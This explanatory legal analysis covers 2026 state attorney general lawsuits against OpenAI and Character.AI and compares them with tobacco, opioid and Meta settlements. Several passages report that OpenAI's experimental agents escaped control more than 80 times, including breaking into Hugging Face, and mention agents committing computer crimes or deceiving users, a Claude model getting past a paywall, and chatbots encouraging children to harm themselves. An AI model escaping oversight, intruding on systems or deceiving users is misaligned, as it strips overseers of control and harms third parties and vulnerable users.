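Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI on November 17, 2026, asking for at least $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards for teenagers. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that he sued in response to incidents across the country, rather than a specific one in Oregon, and because he worried that the technology was outpacing consumer protection. An attorney general can often sue without showing a personal injury, while a private plaintiff who couldn't show one would probably lose on standing before a judge looked at the evidence.

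By the end of that month at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, and Kentucky had sued the company behind Character.AI.

### Why a state can sue when its residents can't

Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can usually enforce it without finding an injured customer. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) explains that in Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to her detriment. The state can therefore win without proving that the practice misled or harmed a particular person.

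California shows the difference most clearly, because a private group and the state sued OpenAI there within four days of each other under the same statute, the Unfair Competition Law. The four nonprofits that want to freeze frontier models had to claim a loss of their own, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not. (The nonprofits' lead lawyer in Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Matthew Platkin, is himself a former attorney general of New Jersey.)

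A state also avoids two obstacles that defeat many suits over small losses. It doesn't have to certify a class, and its residents' arbitration clauses generally don't bind it. In *People v. Maplebear* (2022), San Diego's city attorney sued the delivery company Instacart in the name of the people of California. An appeals court held that the arbitration agreements Instacart's workers had signed did not bind the city attorney, who had not agreed to arbitrate.

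Attorneys general can also sue as parens patriae, on behalf of their residents' general welfare. The Supreme Court set out the modern federal test in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982). A state must have an interest of its own in its residents' health or prosperity, and can't sue only to pursue a few people's private claims. One sign of such an interest is that the state would probably try to address the injury by passing a law. In *Snapp*, Puerto Rico sued Virginia apple growers for allegedly turning away its workers. Fewer than 800 temporary jobs were at stake, but the Court let the case proceed because discrimination against Puerto Ricans affected the whole population indirectly. A suit over chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves would seem to meet the test easily.

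States mostly sue in their own courts, where the federal standing test doesn't apply, and companies have trouble moving these cases to federal court. In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a state suing alone on its residents' behalf was not bringing a "mass action" that the defendants could move there. In its complaint, Florida tries to keep its case in state court by disclaiming every federal claim, including any the complaint could be read to raise unintentionally.

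### Supervising a charity

Attorneys general can also enforce a charity's promises on behalf of its intended beneficiaries, who are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to do so themselves. OpenAI began as a charity whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity as a whole, a group that cannot sue to enforce that purpose.

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so in 2025 it needed both states to accept its plan to become a more conventional company. On October 28, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not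 shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to stopping the release of a model.

The states got these unusually direct controls over a frontier developer without proving that OpenAI had hurt anyone. They could do so only because OpenAI was a charity that wanted their permission. Google and Meta have never had to ask an attorney general for such permission.

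The agreement also failed to prevent the incident that led to California's lawsuit. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, notes that Bonta opened his investigation a year after clearing the restructuring. The committee's strongest power is to stop a release, which does not prevent an experimental model from escaping during testing.

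Under California's nonprofit law, an outsider generally needs the attorney general's permission to sue. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Attorney General Bonta alleging that OpenAI executives had undisclosed stakes in Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI. ArcaMax reports that the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" under the nonprofit law. If Bonta ignores the letter, the matter probably ends there.

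### From subpoena to consent judgment

A state case usually starts with a subpoena or civil investigative demand, which orders a company to produce documents or answer questions before anyone has sued. Private plaintiffs have to sue first, and often have to survive a motion to dismiss, before they see any evidence. This early access to evidence may be the state's biggest advantage when a harm leaves traces only in a company's own records. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026.

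A company may resist a state's subpoenas. Bonta's office sent subpoenas about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A state can ask a judge to enforce its subpoenas. Bonta cited the limited answers in his complaint as a further grievance.

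The state then files a complaint, choosing the court, the legal theories and the defendants. Kentucky named Character.AI's two founders as well as the company, and Florida named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kentucky's choice now looks useful, because Character.AI is bankrupt. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits, but a government can continue a case to protect the public and even win a money judgment. Kentucky would have to join the other creditors to collect that money from the company, but not to collect from the founders, who aren't in bankruptcy.

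If the state wins, the court has to count violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation but doesn't define a violation. Judges have counted misled customers, advertisements or sales, depending on the case. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court cut the total by about $42 million, to $302 million, because the state had not shown what the company's salespeople said to doctors in conversation.

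The table applies California's maximum to three ways of counting. The 10 million misled users are hypothetical.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each time OpenAI lost control of its agents, using the 80 in California's complaint | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each piece of marketing, using the final count in the mesh case | 241,630 | $604 million |
| Each user misled about safety | 10 million | $25 billion |

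No judge is likely to order $25 billion. The statute requires the court to consider how serious and deliberate the violations were and how much the defendant owns, and the federal and state constitutions forbid excessive fines. The judge can choose a much smaller amount for each violation, but even $20 for each of 10 million users would total $200 million.

Penalties counted this way depend on how many people a company misled, which may have little to do with how dangerous its conduct was. Eighty escapes by AI agents could bring a smaller penalty than one misleading advertisement that a million people saw. A state that wants a large penalty therefore has reason to plead deception, even if it is more concerned about the escapes.

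Other states' penalties are higher. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Oregon's maximum is $25,000. Rayfield's $2.035 billion would equal the maximum penalty for exactly 81,400 violations, though OPB describes the money as damages for Oregonians.

A state can also ask for an injunction, and may get one before trial. When a California statute authorises the government to seek an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption. Private plaintiffs do not benefit from it. For California's claims about loss of control, an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than $200,000.

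Most state cases end before a verdict in a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge signs and can enforce like any other court order. The company typically admits no wrongdoing. In California, intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law costs up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing conduct counts as a separate violation.

### What the states allege

The suits look similar in the headlines but differ in how far ahead they look.

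| Suit | Filed in 2026 | Main allegations | Present or future harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | January 8 | Unfair and deceptive practices that endanger children | Present injury |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 1 | Deception, negligence, defective design and public nuisance | Mostly present injury, but one count cites human extinction |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | October 14 | False claims of safety and misuse of children's data | Mostly deception and present injury, with some claims about rogue agents |
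| California v. OpenAI | November 16 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Future loss of control is central |
| Oregon v. OpenAI | November 17 | Misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for teenagers | Deception and present injury |

There appears to have been no ruling on liability in any of them by early December 2026.

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) invokes the state's parens patriae power and its consumer protection law. It alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encourage suicide and expose children to sexual conversations, and that some pose as therapists. The company said in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, but Kentucky says a child can get around this with a false birth date. The state also argues that the founders knew the danger because they had worked on a similar system at Google, which had decided not to release it. One of them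 said in a 2023 interview that big companies worried about products that can "say anything" and that a startup could move faster.

Florida's complaint has ten counts. Four rest on the state's consumer protection statute. One of these uses the federal children's privacy law as evidence of what counts as unfair, but does not seek to enforce that law directly. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The state wants penalties, punitive damages and an order against collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

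The complaint refers to extinction in its defective design count. Florida law lets a plaintiff argue that a design is defective because its dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman know, by their own account, that ChatGPT could cause harm up to "the extinction of humanity", and counts this among the dangers. The next paragraph returns to suicides and violence with the words "More immediately". Florida isn't asking for compensation for the risk of extinction, and it would be hard to show that the version of ChatGPT on sale creates much of that risk. The allegation may persuade a judge or jury that OpenAI was reckless, but the case doesn't depend on it.

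Bernard and Hendrix report that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* puts that charge in its title. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app.

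These suits also mention agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count addresses a risk to everyone, including people who have never used ChatGPT. It will also raise a question about how far Iowa's authority extends, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco. States can regulate what companies sell to their residents, but a judge may hesitate to let one state dictate how a company runs its laboratories in another.

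California's suit against OpenAI is the most direct attempt by any state to deal with future risk. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. Attorney General Rob Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from the experimental models, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how strictly it supervised its tests.

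Bonta argues that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from these experiments. This present cost makes his case less speculative than a forecast of disaster would. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids and hospitals, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

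OpenAI itself admitted to Bonta's office that there had been more than 80 losses of control, but the figure gives little indication of how serious most of them were. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The nonprofits' complaint partly supports him, since it also lists incidents involving Anthropic's models, including one in which Claude got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. His objection to the state's choice of defendant is fair, but it doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI's tests were unsafe.

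### Whether an AI system can be a public nuisance

Public nuisance law began with blocked highways and fouled rivers. It lets a government ask a court to stop the nuisance or make whoever caused it pay for the clean-up. It is attractive for AI cases because it covers harm to the public as a whole and lets a court act before the worst harm has happened, as an Illinois court did with the landfill at Wilsonville.

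The most serious warning for the states comes from Oklahoma's opioid case. In 2019 a trial judge found that Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing of painkillers had created a public nuisance, and ordered it to pay $465 million for a year of treatment and prevention programmes. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed that judgment 5–1 in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), holding that public nuisance doesn't cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It gave three reasons:

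- A dangerous product usually violates the private rights of the people it hurts. Many such injuries together still don't make a violation of a public right.
- A manufacturer loses control of a product when it sells it, so it can't stop the nuisance.
- A manufacturer could face liability forever, however long ago it sold the product and whatever others did with it since.

Florida's nuisance claim could fail for the first reason. Its complaint defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health", but most of the harms it describes are injuries to particular ChatGPT users. A suicide is a private injury, which a court that followed Oklahoma would leave to the family's own suit.

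The other two reasons don't apply well to ChatGPT. OpenAI runs the chatbot on computers it controls and can change or withdraw it at any time, whereas a painkiller maker can't alter pills it has already sold. (A developer that publishes its model's weights, so that anyone can run a copy, is much closer to the painkiller maker.) Control could matter a lot in Florida, where courts rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun makers, in part because the makers no longer controlled the guns that criminals used. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2001 and also objected that the county was trying to regulate firearms through the judiciary. OpenAI can similarly argue that a nuisance suit against it is an attempt to regulate AI through the courts.

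California's claim barely resembles the opioid case, because OpenAI hadn't sold the experimental models to anyone and was running them itself when they attacked Hugging Face. The case is more like one about a factory that stores explosives badly than one about a product. Bonta will have to show that the danger extends beyond the companies whose systems the agents entered, since each of those could bring its own suit. He argues that anything connected to the internet could be attacked next. That makes network security sound like a right the whole public shares, but courts have little experience of treating it that way. OpenAI may argue that it has since fixed its testing, so there is nothing left for a court to stop.

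Oklahoma's ruling doesn't bind any of the courts now hearing these cases, and California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for the nuisance of lead paint in old houses, decades after they had stopped selling it, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. So if California's nuisance claim fails, it will probably fail on the evidence about OpenAI's testing, whereas Florida's could fail on the law before trial.

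### Statutes written for frontier developers

California and New York have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk, and in both states only the government can sue under them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | Similar |
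| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's legislature voted for maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the bill in December 2025. Illinois has since adopted the same lower amounts.

These statutes make some cases much easier to prove because the state only has to show that the developer failed to publish its framework, broke it, or missed a deadline. The state doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely or that anybody relied on a false claim. SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

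The penalties are small for companies of this size. Florida says in its complaint that OpenAI's valuation had passed $850 billion. For a company worth that much, a fine of $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, is about the same as a $1 fine for a person with $850,000. Consumer protection penalties of $2,500 each exceed that maximum after 400 violations, so a developer can face far larger penalties under an older law against misleading customers than under the law written to prevent catastrophes.

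SB 53 also has a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. It makes developers report a loss of control only if the model causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has alleged that this one did. It also covers models that deceive their developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, which might apply on some accounts of the incident. The first page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision from 1872, but not SB 53. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill now before Congress, would more broadly define any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures someone.

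### Whether attorneys general should be doing this

Attorneys general employ consumer protection lawyers, few of whom know how to contain an AI agent. Courts in eleven states may also reach different conclusions about the same company. A specialised regulator could write one set of rules in advance and employ people who understand the subject.

This objection is stronger for some claims than others. A judge can decide without much technical help whether OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe, and what it knew at the time. It is harder to decide whether a testing environment was secure enough. Bonta has made that easier by alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which gives the court a standard that OpenAI's engineers wrote. If he wins, though, someone will have to draft an injunction that makes testing safer without locking in practices that may be out of date in six months.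 The state would need outside experts for that, and probably a technical monitor.

A second worry concerns the private lawyers. Three lawyers from Keller Postman, a plaintiffs' firm, appear on the signature pages of Florida's complaint, and the eight October suits share outside counsel. Such firms often work for a share of the money recovered. This lets a small state sue a company with nearly unlimited legal resources, at no cost to taxpayers if it loses. It also gives the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment to an injunction, which produces no money for them to share. The worst known abuse followed the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, when Texas's attorney general, Dan Morales, who later went to prison, tried to steer millions of dollars in fees to a friend.

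States have tried to control the use of contingency-fee lawyers in government suits. Florida caps their fees on a sliding scale, normally with a limit of $50 million. California's Supreme Court held in 2010 that governments may use them in some public nuisance cases if government lawyers keep control of the decisions. The only lawyers listed on the first page of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint against OpenAI are deputies from his office, so the concern about contingency fees is weaker in that case.

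Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general go on to run for governor. Six of the eight states that sued on October 14 were choosing an attorney general less than three weeks later. The timing looks political, though California and Oregon sued two weeks after the election, and the October group included Arizona's Democratic attorney general as well as Republicans. An official who needs votes also has a reason to care about a harm that costs a million people $15 each, a reason that private lawyers may lack.

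Elections probably distort which cases attorneys general choose more than whether they sue. Voters can easily understand a case about a chatbot that talked a child into suicide. A small chance of a future catastrophe is much harder to campaign on and would be easy to leave to a successor. The suits filed so far fit this pattern. Most centre on children, and catastrophic risk is central only in California's.

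### What Congress could take away

Congress can override state law but had not done so for AI by mid-November 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that the Constitution or existing federal law forbids the statute.

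In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, made a more limited proposal. Their draft would have required large developers to address catastrophic risks and, in return, barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to the subheading of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, Tech Times reports, the White House was discussing a different bargain with Congress that would combine limits on state AI laws with support for child safety legislation.

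On July 23, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, a separate bill that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the broader *Great American AI Act*. Its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require independent audits of large developers and let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports on them. These reports could partly make up for the states' lack of expertise, because states would start an investigation with information that California had to demand by subpoena. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress on November 16, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

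The effect of a ban would depend on its wording. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are plainly laws about developing AI models, so the language in the June draft would probably have suspended most of their requirements. Oregon's suit would have a good chance of surviving because it relies on a general law against misleading customers, which also covers products unrelated to AI. Iowa's count on testing agents and California's nuisance claim are harder cases. Both rely on general laws but seek to control how a company develops its models. A developer would argue that this has the same effect as a state AI law, and a judge might agree. A ban of that kind could therefore leave the states free to sue over what a company told its customers while stopping the few claims aimed at preventing a catastrophe.

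## What state settlements have paid and changed

The states' suits against AI companies are too recent to have achieved much. Older cases about cigarettes, opioids and social media give a better idea of what the AI suits might achieve.

In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest cigarette makers, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years. (The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion.) Most of the states had sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. Since 2021, drug makers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay states and local governments more than $50 billion for their part in the opioid epidemic. In August 2026 Meta lost a case to New Mexico and then settled with nearly every other state. The states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively, and of lying about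 the dangers.

Someone judging these cases would want to know how much the companies paid compared with the harm, where the money went, whether the companies changed their practices, and how long the cases took.

### How much the companies paid

The tobacco payments were huge but small compared with the harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that smoking cost the United States more than $240 billion in health care in 2018 alone. CDC economists put the total cost of opioid addiction and overdose at about $1 trillion for 2017, most of it the value of lost lives and poorer quality of life. The companies did not cause all of these costs. Some people would have smoked without misleading advertising, and much of the opioid toll in 2017 came from heroin and illegal fentanyl. But even if the opioid companies caused only a tenth of the 2017 cost, their share for that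 year alone would be about $100 billion, and $50 billion in settlements would cover about half of it.

Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta's settlement requires it to pay $12.19 billion over ten years. The total rises to about $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and make their own payments. Texas negotiated a separate deal worth up to $1 billion, which brings the maximum to about $18 billion.

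California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were in the second week of a trial against Meta when the company settled. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that they were seeking roughly $200 billion, but *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the four states never gave an official figure. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely, if not impossible.

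The table compares the settlement with these sums and with Meta's income. The last row uses an estimate that Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard published in 2023.

| Benchmark | Amount | Firm payment of $12.19 billion | Maximum of $17.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties the four states sought | About $200 billion | 6% | 9% |
| Meta's worst case | $1.4 trillion | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Meta's profit in 2025 | About $60 billion | 20% | 29% |
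| Instagram's advertising revenue from Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2022 | About $4 billion | 3 times | 4.3 times |

The penalty figures are a poor measure of how much harm Meta paid for, because they depend mainly on the number of violations. Meta also had a reason to quote the highest possible total, because a judge would be more likely to find a larger penalty excessive.

Revenue from advertising to teenagers is more useful for judging deterrence. At the 2022 rate, Instagram would earn the equivalent of the firm payment from those ads in about three years, and Meta has ten years to pay it. Equal instalments would be $1.2 billion a year, or about a week of Meta's 2025 profit. At a discount rate of 5%, the instalments would be worth about $9.4 billion today. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called the sum "hardly a body blow", according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states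 agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury quantified a diffuse harm by estimating how many young people it affected. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. They decided on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024.

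The maximum penalty comes from a 1970 consumer protection law. In today's dollars the same penalty would be about $3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who decided the public nuisance claim without a jury, added $567 million to repair the harm, bringing the total to $942 million, which Meta earns in about six days.

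New Mexico still won far more per resident than the states that settled. Its award comes to about $440 per resident, while California will receive at least $1.5 billion, or about $38 per resident. If New Mexico could have settled at California's rate, a trial was the better choice on money alone as long as the state had more than about a 9% chance of winning and keeping the award. It is far from certain to keep it, because Meta says it will appeal, and Oklahoma lost its opioid award against Johnson & Johnson on appeal.

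### Where the money went

The 1998 tobacco agreement did not require states to spend the money on reducing smoking, or even on health. The Government Accountability Office found that from 2000 to 2005 states allocated about 30% of the money to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and only 3.5% to tobacco control. Many states also sold bonds backed by future payments, giving up later income for immediate cash.

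Spending on prevention is still low. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, calculated that states would collect $25.9 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes in the 2024 budget year and spend 2.8% of it, or $728.6 million, on preventing smoking and helping people quit. The CDC recommends about $3.3 billion a year. The 2.8% figure makes the states' use of the settlement look a little worse than it is, because most of the $25.9 billion is tax revenue. Prevention spending equals roughly a tenth of the settlement payments alone.

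Lawyers in the opioid cases wanted to avoid a repeat. In the largest agreement, worth up to $26 billion from three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson, at least 85% of the money must go towards measures against the epidemic, such as treatment and prevention. Compliance is hard to check, partly because the agreement requires states to report only the money they spend on other things. KFF Health News, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins and the charity Shatterproof, examined what governments did with the more than $6 billion they received from opioid settlements in 2022 and 2023. The governments had spent or committed about a third and set aside another third. The rest could not be traced because many places published no reports.

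Some of the misuse is known. New Jersey's state comptroller found in 2025 that the township of Irvington had spent more than $600,000 of its opioid money on concerts. That year the state's legislature also moved $45 million of settlement money to hospital systems, over the attorney general's objections. Other failures of earmarking are harder to see. If a state spends $10 million of settlement money on addiction clinics and cuts its own clinic budget by $10 million, it has obeyed the agreement without treating any more people. Even so, a much larger share of the opioid money than of the tobacco money has probably gone to repairing the harm.

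Meta's settlement money is also earmarked, but the states have described the earmarks loosely. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that "a significant portion" of the state's share must go towards preventing or repairing social media-related harms to young Californians. The legislature and governor will choose the programmes. In other states, some of the money will pay for after-school activities and crisis services.

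New Mexico law ties the $567 million to repairing harm. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site* explains that the state's nuisance statute generally doesn't allow ordinary damages, so the judge created a five-year fund, much as a court might order a polluter to pay for a clean-up. Of that money, $420 million will go to treatment for young people. The rest will go to prevention, screening and other costs, and state lawmakers will decide how to distribute it.

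None of these arrangements pays each injured child. Under Meta's national settlement, families and school districts can still bring their own suits (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026), but only governments can enforce the settlement's terms.

### Whether the companies changed

The tobacco agreement banned most cigarette billboards, cartoon characters in cigarette advertising, and marketing aimed at children. The companies also had to publish millions of internal documents and dissolve trade groups that had disputed the science. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers paid for much of the settlement, but higher prices also discourage teenagers from smoking. The share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36% in 1997 to less than 4% by 2021.

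Taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes also contributed to that fall. The companies, meanwhile, found ways around the agreement's purpose. According to the Federal Trade Commission, their spending on cigarette marketing rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003. Most of the 2003 money went on discounts that offset part of the price rise.

Meta's settlement regulates the product in much more detail. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either. Meta must also do the following:

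- Silence notifications during school hours and overnight, by default.
- Hide the number of likes and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Offer teenagers a feed that no personalised algorithm selects.
- Answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- Improve its methods for finding children who lie about their age.

An independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information will check compliance and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. This oversight may matter more than any single feature, because the states accused Meta of hiding its own research on the dangers.

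Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on August 26, 2026, hours after the two sides filed it. According to the Daily Journal, she had questioned them that morning and worried about ways around the parental controls. It is not yet known how well the product changes work. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make them, which puts the deadline around the end of February 2027.

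Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, thinks it is a larger weakness that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He also told Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, that two hours of harmful material a day is still harmful. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak. Meta's obligations also end after ten years.

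The conditional payments are meant to bring in Meta's competitors. If Google and TikTok accept similar limits and pay into the fund, Meta's default limit falls to one hour a day, the overnight block grows to nine hours, and the states get almost $5 billion more from Meta. Cigarette makers had a comparable arrangement, under which their payments could fall if they lost sales to companies outside the agreement. The states passed laws that made those companies set money aside for future claims, because passing and enforcing such laws let them avoid the reduction.

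Terms like these stop careful companies from losing customers to careless ones. They also let one defendant help write rules for rivals that were not in court. Calvert reports that critics call the Meta deal "regulatory capture via litigation", and that some of its terms might violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. Engstrom makes a similar observation but counts it in the settlement's favour, because the states obtained changes they would have struggled to get through a legislature.

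New Mexico won at trial, but its order is less ambitious in some respects. A company that wants to end a trial can agree to almost anything, including terms a judge could not impose because the law or the evidence did not support them. The order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and requires warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The changes apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta had no deadline for introducing them. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the judge refused to order a redesign of the recommendation algorithms. He also left strict age verification to the legislature, but required Meta to report on its compliance twice a year for five years, according to the New Mexico Department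 of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

### How long it took

The US Surgeon General warned in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Mississippi did not file the first state suit until 1994. The states reached a national settlement less than five years later.

OxyContin, the painkiller at the centre of the opioid cases, went on sale in 1996, and West Virginia sued its maker in 2001. The big national settlements began twenty years later, after opioid overdoses had killed more than 600,000 Americans. By then illegal fentanyl had replaced prescription pills as the main cause of these deaths, so new controls on the companies' shipments came too late to prevent most of the harm.

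The social media cases moved faster. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, the states sued in 2023, and they settled in 2026. New Mexico's case took 32 months from complaint to judgment, even though Meta first moved it to federal court and later argued that New Mexico's courts had no power over the company. But Meta had evidence of danger more than seven years before the judge's order. In June 2019 its own researchers found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who befriend children in order to abuse them.

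New Mexico may also have to wait years for its money. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal to take "months, if not years" and planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime, News From The States reports.

### What carries over to AI

Suits over chatbots and teenagers look most likely to follow the same course. Oregon and Florida accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about a product that injures children, much as the states accused Meta. Like Meta, OpenAI could introduce time limits or parental controls statewide. New Mexico's order already covers Meta's AI chatbots, because an expert testified that they could produce sexualised conversations with minors.

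An auditor like the one Meta accepted, placed inside an AI laboratory with continuing access to test results, might also tell a state about the next escape by AI agents before another company discovers it, and without a fight over subpoenas. If developers take less care because they fear falling behind, conditional terms could help too. One developer might agree to slower releases or stricter tests on the condition that its main rivals accept them, which would give the states a financial reason to pursue the rivals. Competition law would limit what the companies could arrange among themselves.

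Spreading settlement payments over ten or twenty-five years is riskier with AI companies. Meta can pay out of its profits, but a developer that loses money may not survive that long, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. Long payment schedules also give states a stake in the company's success. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict in favor of smokers. The company warned that it might miss its next payment under the 1998 settlement, and dozens of states supported its request for a smaller bond. A state that depended on an AI developer's payments might hesitate to ask a court to stop a profitable release.

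The record is least helpful for harms that have not happened yet. In each of these cases the states had years of evidence about injured people. Biedscheid cited surveys showing that major depressive episodes among young New Mexicans had more than doubled in about a decade. He also cited an adolescent suicide rate that was 31% higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. Even with such statistics, which do not exist for an AI catastrophe, he had to deal with evidence that family problems, poverty and other causes contributed.

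New Mexico's nuisance law would be a further obstacle. IAPP explains that a court can order remedies only for ongoing harms and "highly probable risks of harm", which would probably rule out an unlikely disaster, however large. California's nuisance law is different, but Bonta's case against OpenAI is also much stronger because it involves a real break-in.

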